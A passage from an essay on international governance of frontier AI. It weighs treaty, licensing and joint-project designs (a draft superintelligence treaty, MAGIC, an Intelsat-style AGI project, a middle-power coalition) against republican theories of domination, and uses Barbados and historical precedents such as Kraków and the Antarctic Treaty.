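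The wording is modest, since enabling verification may mean supplying methods that others use, and convening states means bringing them together without deciding anything for them. The leaders do not specify who would belong, how members would vote, what would happen to a state that ignored the standards, or how a state could leave. They address all UN members, which suggests a broad membership, but an institution that every state helps to found can still have a small board.

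As it stands, this institution could do nothing to the health ministry's 500 chips. A medical cluster is unlikely to cross a capability threshold and would face no penalty if it did. The leaders also ask for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap in countries' access to AI's benefits. The ministry could usefully quote that principle, but it provides no procedure for obtaining chips or contesting a refusal.

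### Does it help that the ban binds the leaders too?

Defenders of the superintelligence treaty can reply that a ban on everyone gives the leading members no privilege. The United States and China would have to stop training at the frontier, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. The health ministry, which was never going to build a frontier system, would give up much less. Stauffacher (2026) argues more generally, in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, that duties based on what a system can do apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models, and that rivals can negotiate on that basis.

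The reply is fairly persuasive. A shared ban would even improve smaller states' options in one respect, because closed models would stop pulling ahead of open-weight ones. But the owners of closed models that exist when the ban begins could keep running them, and nobody could build a new rival to those models.

The lower its threshold, the more an equal rule interferes with a smaller state. Stauffacher would start controls at 10^26 to 10^27 operations and leave everything below that to national discretion, so the ministry's cluster would not be covered. The draft treaty starts monitoring at 10^22. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If their restrictions on research failed to stop this trend, the 16-chip limit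 would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to keep the same level of safety. A more cautious ban therefore puts more of other countries' ordinary research under the Council.

The two founders would obey the same training limits as everyone else, but they alone could change those limits, exempt themselves or end the ban. Scher and colleagues hope that the halt will last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps through a globally monitored project. Under their draft treaty, the Council would decide when that point had been reached and amend the treaty. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of facilities that are sensitive for national security, which would favour the states that have the most of them. The drafters recognise that other states might find this unfair.

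So the reply works well against the complaint that the treaty spares its leading members, but less well against the complaint that it lets them rule other states. It is also a weaker defence of the other designs. Belfield's standards would apply to leading developers too, but those developers could keep building frontier systems if they complied. Taiwan could in principle refuse to supply chips for a non-compliant American company, but it would be reluctant to try because it depends on the United States for its defence. Certification would treat states alike if the certifying body were willing to fail a large one. The institution in the Call for Control would not impose a ban, so the reply does not apply to it.

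Stauffacher doubts that equal duties are enough to win agreement. He argues that most countries will reject a binding regime if those that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them", so the same agreement must include funded access to models and compute. Access would make the ministry better off, but it would reduce domination only if the providers could not easily withdraw it.

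### The four tests

The superintelligence treaty looks worst partly because it specifies what would happen to states that stayed out or left. Other proposals have not yet settled that question, and they should get no credit for leaving it open.

| Design | Exit | Rules | Shared control | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Very poor. A leaver gives up its large clusters and may still face force. | Mixed. The limits are numerical, but two states can change them. | Poor. Other parties advise and hold seats in one division, subject to veto. | Poor. The Council hears complaints about its own members. |
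| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | Poor for large purchases of new chips; unclear for small ones. | Fairly good if the standards are public and the agency applies them. | No voting rule. American allies would probably lead. | No procedure given. |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Depends on how others treat an uncertified state. | Potentially good, since national law applies inside the country. | Good over national law; unclear over the international standard. | Possible in national courts; unclear against a refused certificate. |
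| Institution in the Call for Control | No penalty proposed for staying out. | Standards not yet written. | Addressed to all UN members, with no voting rule. | No procedure given. |

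## Would a joint AI project share control or create another club?

A ban or a licensing system mainly restricts what others can build, whereas a joint AI project would build a system that its members own. A state left out may need that system for its hospitals, and the members could use it to break into the state's ministry computers. They may never use the system against it, but on Pettit's account their power to do so is enough for domination.

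Joint ownership could protect a state better than a seat in a regulator. If a member holds a working copy of the model on its own computers, the other members can't easily take it back. So it matters who can join, who pays, how members vote, where the machines are and what outsiders may do with the result.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single institution should develop all the world's advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Member states would ban all other training runs above a suggested threshold of 10^24 operations, the same limit as in the superintelligence treaty. They would also stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that had not signed or did not comply.

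Researchers would work at one heavily guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore, or possibly in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Any state could join, and members would share the benefits equitably, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Narrow AI systems, including those for medical imaging, would remain legal everywhere. A health ministry that wanted 500 chips would do fairly well if its country signed, but badly otherwise.

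Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would already improve on the present, in which developing countries can do little about how a few foreign companies behave. But they give no voting rule or funding formula. They also want broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, and the consortium would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from member states. A member state could therefore be bound by the ban and entitled to the medicines without having access to the system that produced them.

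Miotti also co-wrote *Taking control* (2023), which says the same consortium would give the world "democratic oversight". Innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe, but the paper's description of the consortium does not specify which leaders would judge or how they would settle disagreements. This gap matters more for a monopoly than for other designs, because a state refused by the consortium would have no other supplier of frontier AI.

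### What Intelsat's poorer members gained

No joint project for frontier AI exists yet, but governments have shared an important commercial technology before. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat's early history as a precedent for AI.

President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in 1961. He wanted a quick success in the space race, and his government wanted influence in developing countries. Otherwise, the American telephone company AT&T would probably have run a private system serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to work with other nations. Within a month, according to Forethought, the government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the first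 negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays at the UN, and it expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

The treaty that followed in August 1964 tied ownership and votes to each member's contribution. Britain published it as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Comsat managed the system. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join later, and Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen did so in 1965. But latecomers together could hold at most 17 per cent, so the American share could never fall below half.

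The United States still needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes on fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so at least one European member had to agree. But if a dispute over the satellite type, budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement could fall to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could only delay decisions on these matters.

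In exchange for these favourable terms, the Americans had promised to renegotiate. The second treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in February 1973 and changed the balance considerably:

- Each member state had one vote in an assembly, which decided on amendments to the treaty and heard complaints from members.
- A board ran the system, with votes based on use, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them.
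- Regional groups of at least five small members could claim up to five extra seats on the board, however little they had invested.
- Comsat lost the management of the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

The cap alone would have left the United States with a veto, because major board decisions normally needed two-thirds of the votes. But the board could also pass a measure if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to join it in blocking a measure.

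Intelsat's poorer members gained mostly as customers. Under the 1971 agreement, every user paid the same rate for the same type of service, and telecommunications companies in non-member states could apply for access on the same terms. When competition later forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor countries too. Forethought thinks prices there would otherwise have been much higher. The satellites also worked with simpler ground stations than AT&T's design would have needed, and members owned their own stations. A state could leave the 1964 treaty on three months' notice if it settled its debts.

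Poorer states had a smaller share of control, since Intelsat's board gave most votes to the heaviest users. Intelsat still treated them reasonably well for several decades, partly because the United States wanted their goodwill. Rich members lost interest once the Cold War had ended and they had fibre-optic cables and rival satellites, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### The same bargain for AI

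Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), labelled as work in progress, turns the precedent into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. Other states and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies could not vote.

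The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would include when to deploy a model, whether to amend the treaty and which countries are in good standing. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, although the draft treaty text leaves out the requirement for founders' agreement. The founders together would hold 67 per cent of the equity, so if they agreed, they would need no other votes.

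The equal shares could be worth a lot to a small country. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year and all 193 UN members were in good standing, Barbados would receive about $260 million, or more than $900 per person. It would also get cheap but restricted access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The stated conditions are narrow. A country must not train very large models without permission or attack the members. But the project itself would decide whether a country had met them, and one that failed would lose the income and all AI-related trade. Barbados's foreign minister would have at least as much reason as before to ask how the members would react to a UN vote.

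Obtaining the ministry's 500 chips is a smaller problem. The draft lists the ability to buy H100s or better as a benefit of membership, so the ministry's country would apparently have to invest in the project before it could buy the chips.

Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries a real say in American AI. The plan probably would give the eight allies that say. The Intelsat precedent is weakest on renegotiation. Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years, and the Americans accepted them knowing that their lead would shrink. The draft for AI would delay the final terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the most important decisions might already have been made, and outsiders might have little left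 to bargain with. Forethought notes that Washington may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

### A project without the superpowers

A coalition of middle powers might avoid the problem, since neither the United States nor China would control it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for one in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from 29 researchers in Oxford and elsewhere. They write for what they call bridge powers, countries with considerable AI talent, data and compute but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone.

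These countries must choose between two bad positions, in their view. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government can take their data, withhold the best models or cut them off. If they don't, they fall behind economically and militarily. By projecting past trends, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Hardly any bridge power could sustain such spending alone, but a group might. The members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff and concentrate the work in a few core facilities. The founders would decide the voting rules and most questions of access.

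One precedent cited for a joint AI project is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. "CERN for AI" is now a common label for very different plans. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, applied it to a European programme of large AI computing centres. CERN itself has 25 member states, which pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each in its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

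Of these features, publication helps outsiders most, because nobody can withdraw a published result. It is also the hardest for an AI project to copy, because publishing a model capable of serious cyberattacks would make it available to criminals as well as hospitals. Abecassis and colleagues borrow CERN's system of contributions but suggest that access to the models could depend on how much a member pays, and they expect to protect industrial secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN for its exclusive control of its equipment. A CERN for AI could publish safety research and moderately capable models, but it would probably have to restrict its most advanced models to members, more like an ordinary club.

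| Design | Members | Funding | Votes | Hardware | Outsiders' rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | No formula | No rule given | One secure site, perhaps in Singapore | None promised; members stop chip exports |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others may invest | Purchase of equity | By equity, with the US at 52% | Half in the US, half in other founding states | Profits and restricted model access while in good standing |
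| Bridge-power project | States with substantial AI resources | Money, compute, data or staff | Left to founders | A few core facilities in member states | Left to founders; possible research partnerships |
| CERN for AI, on CERN's own terms | Mainly European states | By national income | One each | One main site | Use of published results |

### Who the bridge powers leave out

For its members, the bridge-power project would largely answer the objection about domination. South Korea or France would share in running a system that Washington could not withdraw by letter. Barbados could also gain, because a third supplier makes it easier to leave the other two. Abecassis and colleagues add that governments with different interests would find it hard to agree on cutting anyone off completely. Their point is reasonable, and it applies better to a loose coalition than to a single government.

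But they also promise members a stronger position relative to "non-participating countries". Members' companies would get cheap, guaranteed access, and members' governments would help make the rules for everyone else. An outsider that came to rely on the coalition's model would face the same dangers the memo describes with American suppliers. The coalition could read its data, degrade its service or raise its prices. Unless outsiders have enforceable rights, they would depend on the coalition much as its members would otherwise depend on American suppliers.

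The group might also be narrower than the phrase "middle power" suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) objects to definitions based on economic advancement because they leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Its preferred definition covers any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has some hold over how companies deploy AI through its market, regional influence or regulation. Even that wider definition would probably miss Barbados, and a coalition that needs billions of dollars has little reason to adopt it.

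### Leverage through lithography and memory chips

The stronger middle powers can bargain because they control parts of the supply chain. Making AI chips requires ASML's lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Forethought suggests that such countries could press the United States to share control by threatening to withhold their equipment or to supply China instead.

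The threat would be hard to carry out. Stopping deliveries would slow the construction of new data centres, but existing ones would keep running. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources the company makes in California, and South Korea depends on American military protection. The bridge-power project would itself need American chips, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that their plans assume continued access to them. If Washington retaliated, the coalition would probably suffer sooner than the United States. The coalition's leverage may also fade, because the United States could build up its own chip industry or acquire enough chips.

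Only a handful of countries have this leverage, however much it is worth. It explains why the founding members in Forethought's proposal include the Netherlands and South Korea but no Caribbean or African state. Countries that can disrupt the supply chain would share control, and the rest would get at most some of the profits.

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, doubts that middle powers can do much to shape frontier development. As Schwab and colleagues summarise him, he argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that sees control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also thinks that pursuing sovereignty is a misjudged reflex that leaves these states on a "permanent periphery", and that they would do better to govern how people use AI. His criticism extends beyond joint projects, but the spending figures support it in their case. The European Union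 had committed about €20 billion to the relevant computing centres, while American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that a coalition need not match this spending, since DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for much less. Even a project that fell short would leave its members with trained staff, data and infrastructure. Those benefits are a decent argument for the investment, but they don't show that the project would reduce dependence. If the coalition ended up several months behind, free open-weight models might serve its members nearly as well. The memo says open models lag by three months in one passage and by more than six in another.

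The case for building a joint model is stronger if governments stop developers from openly releasing the most capable models, as the memo predicts. But a coalition that excluded Barbados and built an equally capable model would have the same reasons to keep it closed, so Barbados would still lack access.

### Open accession, guaranteed access and the host state

If any state may join on terms that the project publishes in advance, the founders can't keep out a country just because they dislike it. Intelsat came close to this, and a seat on its committee was cheap. In 1964 a seat required a 1.5 per cent share of an estimated $200 million, or $3 million, and small states could combine their shares to reach it.

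Frontier AI would cost far more. Forethought projects that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A board seat in its plan requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, which for a project of that size would be over $10 billion, more than Barbados's economy produces in a year. The founders could also vote to exclude an applicant that was willing to pay and obey the rules. Small states would have a real chance only if the project let them pool their investments and offered regional seats like those Intelsat introduced in 1973.

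Guaranteed access for non-members would matter more to most countries. A treaty could entitle every state to use the project's models at the price members pay, with a fixed notice period before any suspension. This would protect the Barbadian hospitals well under the rules test, and Intelsat offered equal prices without going bankrupt. Forethought's plan does not guarantee this access, because non-members could use only the models the project chose to offer.

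The state that hosts the hardware may be able to break the promises of membership and access. Under Forethought's proposal, half of the data centres would be in the United States, and an American company such as OpenAI or Anthropic might well do the development. To guard against this danger, Forethought proposes that leaders of all the founding states should have kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine.

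These measures would make a secret takeover harder, but they are less convincing against a determined host. The data centre has to unlock the model to run it, so the American machines would contain a working copy whenever the model was in use. American soldiers could disconnect a kill switch if they reached it before anyone used it. The host would also keep the chips and many of the engineers, and could train a replacement. A kill switch may stop the United States from becoming a hegemon, but it would not keep hospitals running, because a radiologist in Barbados would lose the model whether the host seized it or an ally shut it down.

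The host might need only a letter like the Commerce Department's in June 2026, rather than soldiers. A treaty could make such an order unlawful by giving the project legal immunity. The 1971 agreement provided for Intelsat to negotiate privileges and immunities with the country that hosted its headquarters. Breaking a treaty with eight close allies would have more serious consequences than writing to one company. That should deter a government in ordinary disputes, but much less so if it believed that whoever controlled the machines would control the first superintelligence.

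Moving the site elsewhere changes the risk. Singapore would find it harder than the United States to exploit a system it had seized, but also harder to defend one against a great power. Spreading the data centres among several members, as the bridge-power plan does to some extent, gives the hosts some security but does little for states without a data centre. Intelsat largely avoided this problem because its satellites were in orbit, its members owned the ground stations, and capturing a satellite would not have made anyone much more powerful.

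A guarantee of access is worth more if the project gives Barbados its own copy of a model than if it offers a connection to a data centre in Virginia. The project could safely hand over copies of models for routine hospital work, but not of systems that could attack power grids or design weapons. For those systems, smaller states would depend on the host's restraint even if they had joined the project.

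## Is domination by several powers less objectionable than domination by one?

A defender of these proposals can concede that they would leave Barbados dominated and still argue that a country is better off under several powers than under one. The comparison makes sense because, on the modern republican view that Pettit (2026) describes in *Domination and Subordination*, any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent. It is less obvious that adding powers makes a country less dominated.

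### The case for several powers

The argument begins with the claim that members check one another. Suppose the American government wants to suspend the hospitals' model because of how Barbados voted at the United Nations. A hegemon could do so alone. If China sat on the same council, it might object, perhaps because it had voted the same way as Barbados. The check requires China to disagree with the United States on this particular question, though not to care about Barbadian patients. But two governments that compete over Taiwan may well agree about a Caribbean hospital, or one may drop its objection in return for something it wants more.

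Another premise is that smaller states can play the powers off against each other. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later supplied loans and engineers. Egypt had this option because the two powers acted separately. If they had run a joint fund for dams, Egypt would have had only one place to apply. This is a good argument for keeping rival suppliers, but it counts against any club whose members agree on common terms of supply. A smaller state could still lobby one member of such a club to block the others.

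That only helps if the members cannot act without each other's agreement. This remaining premise is the strongest, because states can write it into a treaty. But few of the proposals require agreement for everything. The draft superintelligence treaty lets any party attack a suspected site without asking the Council first, and in Forethought's joint project the United States could make most decisions alone.

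### Kraków and the Concert of Europe

Rival powers have often agreed at the expense of a smaller state. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia managed Europe's main disputes through conferences and consultation, an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. France joined in 1818. The Concert helped prevent a general war between the great powers for almost forty years, which also benefited smaller states.

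The peace settlement of 1815 made the Polish city of Kraków and some surrounding countryside a permanently free and neutral state. Austria, Prussia and Russia became its protectors and promised to keep armed forces out. But all three also ruled parts of the former Poland, so they feared Polish nationalism. Their troops entered the city in 1836. After Polish rebels rose there in 1846, the three protectors agreed that Austria should annex it. Britain and France, which had also signed the settlement, only protested, and did so separately because they had just quarrelled over marriages in the Spanish royal family.

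On paper, Kraków was well protected by three guarantors, a written promise and two other great powers with standing to object. The guarantors were rivals in general, but they agreed about Kraków, and their agreement was enough to let Austria take the city. The episode doesn't show that three protectors are worse than one, because Austria alone might have taken it sooner.

The international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls this kind of order "legalised hegemony" in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), and traces it from the Concert to the United Nations. In such an order, a group of powerful states holds special rights and duties, smaller states recognise that status, and the great powers treat one another roughly as equals. Unlike ordinary inequality, this ranking has legal support, so it may outlast the power behind it, as with the vetoes that Britain and France still hold in the Security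 Council.

Putting an arrangement in legal form can also help weaker states, because it gives them a text to reject. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the great powers supported a permanent court on which they would always have judges while most other states took turns. Ruy Barbosa, the Brazilian delegate, led the opposition, and the conference could not agree on how to choose the judges. Smaller states had no comparable opportunity to reject the American chip rules.

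A club can also make it harder to know whom to blame. When an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia's prime minister knew whom to call. If a council suspended the hospitals' model after a secret vote, every member could tell Barbados privately that the others had insisted. Requiring unanimity would reduce this problem, since any member could have blocked the decision, and publishing the votes would largely solve it.

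But publishing them would not identify everyone who made the suspension possible. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) distinguishes the party that dominates from the many people who may share responsibility for the domination. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped maintain slavery without owning slaves. The Netherlands could similarly help maintain the council's power by withholding ASML's machines from states the council disliked.

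Compared with the present, the loss of rival suppliers is probably the most serious drawback of a club. But Barbados would have no rival supplier under a hegemon either, so this is a stronger objection to replacing today's partial competition with a club than to preferring a club to a hegemon.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that in a given year each power wants to interfere with Barbados with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A hegemon then interferes with probability 0.3. If two powers must agree, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If five must agree, it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002.

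Now suppose any member may act alone. Barbados then escapes interference only if every member refrains, so the chance of interference is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, with two powers and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, with five.

| Rule and interests | One power | Two powers | Five powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree, independent wishes | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Majority must agree, independent wishes | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
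| Any may act alone, independent wishes | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Wishes always coincide, any rule | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

So the decision rule and the alignment of interests matter more than the number of members. Partial alignment is the most realistic case. If the powers' wishes coincide half the time and are independent otherwise, the chance under unanimity is about 0.20 with two members and 0.15 with five. More members cannot bring it below 0.15, because half the time they all want the same thing.

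What the members have to agree to also matters. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, either the American or the Chinese inspector can stop most of the health ministry's serious training runs by refusing to sign. On these numbers, the chance of a refusal is 0.51, compared with 0.3 if only Washington had to sign. But the two governments can make the ministry's country give up its hardware only if both agree, and the chance of that is 0.09. A unanimity rule protects a smaller state only when the state can carry on as before if the members fail to agree.

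Making interference this difficult would also make it harder to suspend a dangerous model. If all five powers had to approve a suspension, the developer's home state could block it. A club could avoid this problem by requiring wide agreement to cut off a user but letting a few members order a developer to pause. The developer's home state would then have to accept that it could not block a pause.

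### Does a low probability remove domination?

Pettit would not accept a probability of 0.002 as a measure of how free Barbados is. He objects to the uncontrolled ability to interfere, which even a kindly slave owner has. If a low probability of interference were enough for freedom, the slave could become free by flattering his owner. Pettit rejects such "liberation by ingratiation", as Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*. Barbados could likewise lower the 0.3 by voting as the powers wished, but that would not make it independent.

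Probability still has a place in the republican view. Lovett and Pettit accept that no protection is perfect. They want non-interference to be as probable as possible in every scenario, including the ones in which a powerful party turns hostile, however unlikely those are. We can redo the illustration on that basis by assuming that the United States has already decided that it wants to interfere:

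- As a hegemon, it succeeds with probability 1.
- If it needs the consent of one other power, it succeeds with probability 0.3.
- If it needs the consent of four others, it succeeds with probability 0.008.
- If any member may act alone, it succeeds with probability 1 again.

A unanimity rule therefore gives Barbados protection against the United States that even Pettit should value. But if all the members turn hostile at once, they succeed with probability 1 under every rule, and nothing outside the council can stop them. So unanimity can reduce domination by each member while leaving domination by the council in place.

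Whether a member's veto counts as a proper check depends on an open question in republican theory. According to Lovett and Pettit, some republicans think the weaker party must exercise control itself, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by third parties who make common cause with it. On the second view, a council member elected by Caribbean states could protect Barbados from the rest. China's occasional objections would not be enough, because China could withdraw them whenever it liked.

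The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a view of freedom as the absence of interference, think probability can explain what is wrong with domination. Their view of freedom seems ill-suited to this, because *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter 2007) holds that other people make someone unfree to do something only if they make it impossible. On this view, if a neighbour opens his garden door but credibly threatens to kill Carter for going through it, Carter is still free to enter the garden.

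They add that a person's overall freedom depends on which actions he can combine. Moen retells Kramer's example of Barry, a bully who stops Ernest from eating an apple until Ernest grovels. Ernest was already free to grovel and then eat, so grovelling gains him no new freedom. But he is less free overall because he can't eat the apple without grovelling. Similarly, Barbados can vote against the council's members, and it can have working hospitals, but it may not be able to do both. The more probable the suspension, the greater the loss of freedom. On this view, a council of five that needed unanimity would take away almost none of Barbados's freedom if its members decided independently, while a council whose members could act alone would take away a great deal.

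Republicans have tried to answer the problem without relying on the low probability of interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a test by Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett, under which people can ignore the possibility that a powerful party might interfere if no one would behave differently once it became common knowledge that the party was not the interfering type. In a patriarchal society, employers might start offering jobs to a woman once they learned that her husband would not object. In San Francisco, the same news would change nothing. The council fails this test because the Barbadian foreign minister would stop asking her staff how its members might react if she learned for certain that they would never retaliate.

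Critics reply that "ignorable" is only another word for "improbable enough". They also imagine a husband who has complete power to keep his wife at home, although everyone knows she is terminally ill, deeply depressed and does not want to go out. Learning that he means well would change nobody's behaviour, yet they hold that he still dominates her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the wider dispute as unresolved.

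For many institutions, the disagreement between Pettit and his critics Carter and Kramer does not need resolving. Moen argues that legal protection good enough to satisfy Pettit is practically the same as what Carter and Kramer would want. Enforceable rights would serve Barbados on either theory. The theories diverge when the council's power is unchecked but its current members are friendly. Pettit's caution seems wiser here, because estimates of what governments want go out of date. An election could double the estimate of 0.3, and few foreign users are likely to have planned for the American order of June 2026.

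### Does an unformed bloc already dominate?

If any group that could combine against Barbados already dominates it, a treaty between the United States and China would create no new domination, since the two governments could combine today. This is an implication of Keith Dowding's coalition problem, which Thomas Simpson (2017) develops in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* with a story about three masters and a slave. None of the masters can interfere alone, but any two can. In one version, the first master is ready to interfere and the other two refuse to join him. In another, all three are benevolent.

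Thomas Simpson thinks that the slave is dominated in both versions, since either way he has good reason to please the masters and only their goodwill protects him. But if unformed groups can dominate, then everyone is unfree, including kings and presidents. Pettit cannot easily dismiss such groups, since he thinks that citizens keep their government in check partly because they could rise against it together. If that unformed group has real power, it is hard to see why the three benevolent masters do not.

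Lovett and Pettit reply that only a capable team, much like Lovett's latent team, can dominate. Its members must be placed so that, if they wanted to interfere, each would know that the others did too, and they would all see a way to do it. Any two neighbours of a woman who jogs through a park every evening could overpower her, but they do not dominate her, because two would-be muggers would not normally know of each other's wishes and it would be risky to ask. White customers in a café in the segregated American South did dominate a Black customer, even while he drank his coffee in peace, if they all knew that the others would help to throw him out.

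A team may also be able to act together for one purpose but not another. Citizens with strong civic groups and a tradition of protest may be able to resist an unconstitutional government. But they could not easily organise an attack on a randomly chosen person, because the norms that make resistance possible would lead them to condemn such an attack.

By this standard, a US–China bloc that has yet to form does not dominate Barbados, although the United States alone may. Talks between the two governments do not give them a shared way to cut off Barbados's hospitals, but a treaty creating a council like the imagined one would. A treaty that only let them ban very large training runs would give them much less power. This is why letting a council extend its own powers, as the draft treaty does, is so dangerous.

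The reply is weaker for governments than for muggers, because the United States and China have embassies and can sound each other out without much risk. Lovett and Pettit concede that people may have good reason to fear a team that could easily become capable, but insist that the team does not dominate anyone until it becomes capable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this has "something of an ad hoc feel", and cites a later argument by Thomas Simpson that many large or well-placed groups would still count as capable. Two governments whose companies develop most frontier AI are well placed, so in this case there may be little difference between a serious threat of domination and domination itself.

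Simpson's first version of the story also shows a weakness in unanimity. Suppose China wants to suspend the hospitals' model and the United States refuses. The hospitals can then keep running only as long as the United States keeps refusing, so Barbados would be wise to please it. The unanimity rule prevents the interference but leaves Barbados dependent on a patron. A larger council with several reliable objectors would reduce this dependence, because no single objector could demand much in return for its vote.

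### The Antarctic Treaty and Malaysia's challenge

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959, is a club that has worked reasonably well. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and suspends the dispute over who owns which part. Any UN member may join, but only the consultative parties can vote. These are the twelve founders and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, such as by building a station. They decide by consensus, and the founders included Chile, Norway and Belgium as well as the United States and the Soviet Union.

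In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that uninhabited lands such as Antarctica belonged to the whole international community. Fourteen states then had a vote under the Antarctic Treaty and were beginning to negotiate rules for mining. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put Antarctica on the Assembly's agenda in 1983. They objected that a few states were deciding Antarctica's future and that poorer countries could not afford the research required to get a vote.

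The consultative parties replied that the treaty was open to everyone and had kept the peace. The parties became somewhat more open. India and Brazil gained votes in September 1983, and from that year members without a vote could attend the consultative meetings. Pressure from the UN probably helped, although both countries had also sent expeditions. But from 1985 most treaty members refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica, and the Assembly could not make them change.

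The consultative parties adopted a mining convention in 1988. Australia and France blocked it the following year by refusing to accept it, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining, as the General Assembly had called for. The checks between members thus produced what many outsiders wanted, but outsiders could not have forced it. Malaysia finally joined the treaty in 2011, without voting rights.

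Consensus also protects the privileges of those who already have a vote. Canada, which does extensive polar research, asked to become a consultative party in 2024. Admission requires consensus, the same rule that stopped the mining convention, and the existing consultative parties could not agree to admit it.

Antarctica is an easy test case for domination. Malaysia lost little by staying outside the treaty for half a century, because no Malaysian hospital depended on Antarctica. The consultative parties could affect Malaysia's share of any future mineral wealth, but they could not use the continent to put pressure on its government. Malaysia's complaint would have been much stronger if they had controlled the world's supply of antibiotics under the same rules. In how much states depend on it, frontier AI is becoming more like antibiotics than like Antarctica.

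A club for AI could still come close to passing. It might have ten members with different interests, three of them elected by states without a frontier developer. It could ban training runs above a very high limit, but it could not extend its own powers. To act against any state, it would need the consent of at least two of the elected members. Hospitals could keep the models they already had and buy from rival suppliers. Barbados would still have reason to want an independent appeal, but it would have much less to fear from any one government or from a deal between two.

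A club of powers fails to protect smaller states from domination if its leading members want the same things from those states, or if each member can withhold permission on its own. It fails more badly if it also controls every supplier and can expand its own powers. If two governments jointly licensed every frontier model and both had to sign each licence, the arrangement would protect smaller states poorly even if the two distrusted each other, because a country such as Barbados would have to satisfy both before it could use a new model.

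## What does the Security Council veto show?

Since 1946, a few great powers on the United Nations Security Council have each been able to block its decisions and have together been able to bind all other states. The Council is the longest trial so far of the kind of joint control that some people propose for frontier AI. Its record suggests that the veto alone does outsiders less harm than the Council's power to bind states that have no seat and each permanent member's power to block changes to the rules.

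### The voting rules

The United Nations Charter gives permanent seats on the Security Council to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where all 193 members have one vote each, elects ten more states to the Council for two-year terms. Barbados has never been elected.

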